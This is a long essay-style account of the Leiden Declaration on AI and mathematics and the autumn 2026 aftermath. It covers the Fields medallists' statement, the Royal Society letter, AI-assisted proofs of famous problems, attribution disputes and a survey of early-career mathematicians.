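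Signing then slowed. In their August paper on phase retrieval, de Dios Pont and colleagues gave a figure of around 3,000, only about 400 more than in mid-June. Undated signatory pages on the Leiden Declaration website showed 4,176 names and then 4,443. If the August estimate was right, both totals must be more recent and the list grew by almost half after the summer, for which the events of September are the obvious explanation.

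People sign with an ORCID, a free identifier that links researchers to their publications, or with an email address that the site verifies. The site displayed 100 names when the total stood at 4,443. Of these, 77 had an ORCID mark, 19 had a verified email address and four had neither. These checks make it harder to sign as somebody else, but they do not establish that a signatory is a mathematician, because anyone can register for an ORCID. The site also has a form for reporting impersonation.

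The Leiden Declaration has more than 4,400 signatories, but many are not mathematicians, so calling them "4,400 mathematicians" would be inaccurate. Alongside professors at MIT and Stanford, the list includes a Brazilian diplomat, a data scientist at a shipping company and a high-school student. It also includes an association, Asociatia Grupul Verde, although the site's rules allow only individuals to sign.

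The comments also show that people signed for incompatible reasons. Logan Greenland, a graduate student at Texas State University, sees mathematics as an art and thinks AI's place in it should be "nonexistent". Vedaprabhu Basavarajappa, who runs a technology company, uses AI to test assumptions and speed up technical thinking, and signed because he thinks people should still check the results. Another signatory described a verification service his own laboratory had built. Denis Bonheure of the Université Libre de Bruxelles wants further declarations on the prizes and grants that technology companies give to scientists, a subject the working group hardly discusses.

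The list of signatures is good evidence that people who disagree about AI can accept the same text, but poor evidence of what proportion of mathematicians agree with it. Nobody can sign against the declaration, and some mathematicians who broadly agree with it, including Timothy Gowers, have not signed.

### The website and the posting to arXiv

Two members of the working group, Johannes Schmitt and Bartosz Naskręcki, run the website, while Jim Portegies deals with the press and with institutions that want to endorse the text. By the autumn the administrators had moved the main list of signatories to the homepage, below the Declaration. The site also had institutional endorsements and a news page with articles and events.

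The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* appeared on arXiv in September. The working group did not revise the recommendations, and the document still states that it reflects AI as of May 2026.

Researchers had already begun to cite the Declaration as they would a paper. *Mathematical Illustration* lists a June *New York Times* article under the title "AI is challenging the core values of mathematics", which was the headline of the press release. The newspaper's own headline was about mathematicians urging caution. Hadari and Koberda, who also cite the Declaration, give the sort of disclosure it asks for. They say they used ChatGPT to search the literature, develop ideas, and edit and criticise their essay, and they take responsibility for the result.

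### The Fields medallists' statement

On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. According to *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026), about 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours and found that, under a smooth outside force, the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. A computer checked the proof.

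Three days later, 25 Fields medallists published their own statement. Tao (2026), in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, gives the full text and explains that it came out of a week of discussion among them. Tao regretted that they had no time for "a more consultative process, as with Leiden", but they thought the situation too urgent to wait. They did borrow the Declaration's idea of inviting others to sign.

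The medallists argue, as Tao had in his essay, that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Famous open problems have served as landmarks of that understanding, but AI companies treat them as benchmarks for their models. The medallists fear that mass-producing "true/false" statements in this way could destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop.

Most of this is compatible with the Declaration, which also places understanding above results. The medallists are blunter about the companies, whose goals they call "severely misaligned" with those of mathematicians. They also offer much less practical guidance. The working group makes 23 recommendations and says who should carry out each, whereas the medallists conclude only that mathematicians, companies and society must address the issues urgently.

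The two groups of authors also differed. The medallists won their prizes between 1978 and 2026 and can speak with great authority about what counts as good mathematics. But the working group included a historian, an anthropologist and a postdoctoral fellow, who could see the profession from outside or from a junior position. No student helped write the medallists' statement, although it calls students one of the profession's most precious resources.

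The statement was far more popular than the Declaration. Proofs and Prompts reported over 7,000 signatures within a week, compared with roughly 2,000 for the Declaration in the same time. Famous names and the timing helped, and agreeing with the statement takes little effort.

Signatories of the Declaration accept that authors should disclose their tools and look for missing sources, while the medallists make no demands about how their supporters work.

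### Replies to the medallists

M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, was left "completely dissatisfied". In a reply published by Proofs and Prompts, Doğan answers the claim that companies have different goals with "Well, of course". Doğan agrees that mathematics is about understanding, but points out that universities count papers and journals compete for results. On this view, it would be strange to build institutions that reward output and then blame machines for producing it efficiently. Doğan thinks twenty-five Fields medallists wasted a chance to push for different rewards.

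The Declaration is less open to this objection because it tells organisations and funders what to do. But it mostly treats hiring and recognition as things AI may disrupt, not as things that were already going wrong.

In *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else*, Pachter (2026) agrees with the medallists about the companies but says that mathematicians have not nurtured students and ideas with great care either. Pachter also finds it ironic that people who complain about rushed announcements released their own statement in a rush.

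Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, whose reply appeared beside Doğan's, compares solving hard problems to finding longitude at sea, a once-prized skill that nobody mourns now that satellite navigation has made it trivial. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, was not answering Nguyen but gives a good reason to doubt the comparison. A sailor knows to ask where the ship is, but people who need mathematics often don't know which question would help them, and Cohn argues that they can't work it out without the relevant understanding. If so, a machine that answers every question still leaves much of the work undone.

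### How the press covered the statement

News outlets still cited the Declaration over the summer. The Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo's report on the July prizes, *Fields medal awarded to 4 young mathematicians*, called AI's proofs promising but risky and cited the Declaration for the risks, a fairer summary than most of the June headlines gave.

The Declaration stopped getting attention in September. Howlett doesn't mention it in *Scientific American*, though the magazine had covered it in June. Howlett connects the medallists' statement to the Navier–Stokes result and to Tao's change of mind. In the spring Tao had appeared in the OpenAI video that prompted Harris's remarks to AFP, and he now called the video "that infamous advertisement". Howlett also reports the launch of the Association for Human Mathematics, which its founders had been preparing before OpenAI's announcement. The link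 between the medallists' statement and that announcement is better supported than the link between the Declaration and the unit distance result, because the medallists wrote their statement in the same week as the announcement.

*25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, explains the argument about landmarks and proxies at length and makes clear that the medallists accept AI's progress. *Ведущие математики мира написали открытое письмо об опасности ИИ* (2026), from the Russian agency RIA Novosti, is cruder. Its title refers to an open letter about the danger of AI, and the article reports that AI itself is harming mathematics, whereas the medallists had blamed the companies' use of problems as benchmarks. RIA Novosti illustrated the story with an AI-generated picture.

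*수학 벤치마크하는 AI, 심각하다*, a Korean article by Jeong Jong-o (2026) for iNews24, compares the two documents through an interview with Park Han-woo, a dean of social sciences at Yeungnam University. Park reads the Declaration as a warning not to let AI's answers replace human judgement and responsibility, and the medallists' statement as going a step further by warning not to let speed replace understanding. But Park also credits the medallists with demanding that authors disclose automated tools and take responsibility for citations. Those demands are in the Declaration and not in the medallists' text, which suggests that by mid-September even an informed reader could confuse the two documents.

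### The letter to the Royal Society

On 16 September, 42 fellows and foreign members of the Royal Society, Britain's science academy, wrote to its president, Paul Nurse. Their *Open Letter to Paul Nurse* expresses "extreme concern about the pace of development of AI" and its implications for humanity and civilisation. Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI 'emergency'* (2026) reported almost 200 signatories by the next day. Luckhurst (2026) later reported 500 further endorsements in *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?*

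The fellows were worried about human extinction, which the Declaration does not mention, although it refers to warfare, surveillance, political disruption and environmental damage. Luckhurst links the letter to warnings from AI executives of a 10 per cent chance of extinction within a decade. The fellows' demand is also much narrower. According to Kovalenko's (2026) summary for Ukrainian readers, *МАТЕМАТИКИ ГОВОРЯТЬ ПРО НАДЗВИЧАЙНУ ЗАГРОЗУ ВІД ШІ*, they want the society to call the situation an emergency and to use its authority to tell the government and the media that it is one.

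The fellows also set a condition that the working group had not, stating that none of them has any significant involvement with AI companies. Tao supported the letter but could not sign it because of past collaborations with industry. The rule protects the signatories from suspicion that they are exaggerating AI's power to advertise it, but it also excludes some of the people who know the systems best.

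In *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, the Oxford mathematician Ben Green (2026) responds to people who ask whether the alarm is "just hype from the AI companies". He replies that mathematicians can see the speed of development for themselves. This conflicts with the June headlines about hype, but it is consistent with the recommendation behind them, in which the working group told governments to ask experts instead of relying on press releases. In the letter, 42 experts with no stake in the companies said that the progress was real and that it frightened them. Mathematicians have no special authority, however, on whether progress in mathematics is much evidence about the risk of extinction.

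The Royal Society held a meeting on mathematics and AI on 29 October, which Green co-convened. About 300 people filled the room and another 700 took part online. Luckhurst doubts that the fellows had a conference in mind.

### Reliability

The events of the autumn weakened the Declaration's warning about plausible but unreliable arguments more than its other warnings, at least for the famous results, because computers checked both OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof and Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The usual caution that a formal proof's definitions may not match the intended problem matters less for the Riemann hypothesis, which is short to state.

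The 722 manuscripts that OpenAI posted on 6 October are a more mixed case. OpenAI withdrew three of them a day later because of a sign error, Retraction Watch (2026) reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. Three is a small proportion of 722, though one day is little time to read that many papers. The Xena Project (2026), in *...and the proof is checked in Lean*, found that about 45% came with computer-checkable code. Somebody has to read the arguments in the other four hundred or so, which is the burden on reviewers that the working group had described.

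Some of the June coverage has aged badly. AFP wrote of "alleged" solutions, and the Croatian site Bug.hr turned "unreliable" arguments into "completely incorrect" ones. The working group had been more careful, writing about "current" techniques and dating its text to May. Laurent Waxweiler, who has a doctorate in mathematics and works outside academia, made a similar point when he signed the Leiden Declaration, calling it "contingent in its technical diagnoses, but durable in its political and epistemological principle".

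The Riemann proof is also a partial answer to David Bachman, who had imagined in June that the shortest proof might run to 10 billion lines. Alpöge's first version had 17 million lines, and a version posted five days later had 76,000. Michael Rubinstein (2026) confirmed in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the shorter version was also correct. It is still about five times as long as the Lean proof of the unit distance result, but a team of people could read it.

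### Attribution

A dispute in autumn 2026 gave the working group more support on this point, though in a form it had not quite foreseen. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who had been working on Navier–Stokes with Alpöge, says that OpenAI took up their method after hearing about their unpublished work. According to Live Science, OpenAI denies having seen the work and denies that Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool in the preceding two months could have influenced its model.

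The Declaration tells authors to search for the sources that an AI tool fails to cite. That advice doesn't help much with an idea that is not yet in print and may have spread through conversation. Outsiders can't settle such a dispute by checking the proof, because they would need to know what people at the company had heard and when, and what the model had learned from. The medallists wrote of "severe attribution and plagiarism questions" three days after the announcement, and cases like this made those words sound less abstract than the Declaration's remarks on citation.

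The Riemann proof raised the older question of who deserves the credit. Alpöge had guided the approach, but said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The working group wants all the credit to stay with humans. Alpöge's account is more candid than that rule would require, and probably more useful for understanding how the proof came about.

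### Publicity

In June the working group complained that companies announced results "often without any research paper". OpenAI's October release came with papers, but there were now far more than anyone could evaluate. The medallists had already objected to the rush, which leaves no time to write up a result properly or identify the new idea in it.

Alpöge announced the Riemann proof in a note on a website, the sort of informal channel that the working group distrusts. But the Declaration accepts "peer-review or community scrutiny", and the Lean community scrutinised the proof within a day, faster than any journal could. Publicity before peer review therefore looks less dangerous than it did, at least as far as correctness is concerned. Nobody can speed up the judgement of what a proof means in the same way, and the press will usually have moved on before experts have made it.

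The companies still have an incentive to exaggerate, but anyone who took the slogan about hype as a forecast was wrong within months. *Scientific American*'s subheading about AI "overpowering humans in math" was a poor description of the Declaration in June, though by December it was a passable description of the year.

### Autonomy

The newspaper *NRC* had summed up the June debate with the headline "Don't let big tech decide which mathematics matters". The autumn's most famous results don't straightforwardly support that fear, since mathematicians chose both problems long before AI companies existed. In their draft vision for Dutch mathematics, Brune and van Erven similarly write that the solutions are exciting because a community has long cared about these questions, and that plenty of equally difficult problems are of no interest.

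The October manuscripts are closer to what the working group had in mind. OpenAI gave its model thousands of open problems, and the ones on which it reported results are necessarily those that suited the model. If mathematicians now spend their time digesting those results, the model's strengths will have shaped their agenda without anyone ordering it. It is too early to know whether that is happening. Brune and van Erven want humans to decide which questions deserve limited resources and to give more status to people who explain AI-assisted results. The second proposal might work against the first, because people who explain AI-assisted results are also letting the machines' output determine what they work on.

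### What early-career mathematicians expect

The working group wrote that AI threatens students and early-career mathematicians most, and few June reports did more than repeat this. In October three MIT researchers published some evidence in *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026), a survey of 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months.

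Almost all of the 268 volunteers answered before OpenAI released its manuscripts on 6 October, and all of them answered before the Riemann proof, so the figure may understate how they feel now. But it measures expectations, and the volunteers may be more worried than the colleagues who didn't reply. Some may expect to leave because they fear universities will hire fewer mathematicians, and others because they no longer want the job.

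The second possibility deserves more attention than the Declaration gives it. Kwon Hyun-woo, a doctoral student at Brown University whom Jeong interviewed, says that students learn by getting stuck on exercises and finding their own way out, but that a language model is always at hand to offer a single easy answer. Better disclosure rules would not remove the temptation to take that answer.

Some June headlines also look more reasonable in light of the survey. *Trouw* asked "What is still our role?", and Ars Technica wrote of threats to the "profession". Both went beyond the declaration, which is mainly about values, but they were closer to what many young mathematicians were thinking by the autumn.

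### The workshop in Amsterdam

The AIM network scheduled a half-day workshop for Dutch mathematicians on 4 December at Centrum Wiskunde & Informatica, the national research institute for mathematics and computer science in Amsterdam. Portegies was one of the organisers. AIM invited everyone from doctoral students to senior staff and required no expertise in AI. The programme set aside 90 minutes for small-group discussion, a format the Leiden workshop had also used.

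The starting point was the draft by Brune and van Erven, which builds on the Declaration but differs from it in tone. They open by predicting that people will remember 2026 as "the year in which mathematics changed". In June, the working group had insisted that mathematicians have a choice about "whether and how" to adopt AI. Six months later, Brune and van Erven no longer asked whether AI would be part of the subject's future, and their Dutch draft was almost entirely about how to adopt it.

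Its first heading is "Affirm the humanity of mathematics". The Declaration's corresponding recommendation was to affirm the humanity of *authorship*, which Gowers and several signatories had found hard to accept. Brune and van Erven instead base their argument on trust, teaching and community, which don't depend on who found the proof. For example, they want teachers to experiment with AI tutors without giving up personal contact, and they cite students' experience of remote study during the pandemic. AIM planned to revise the draft after the workshop and publish it as a shared vision for mathematics in the Netherlands.
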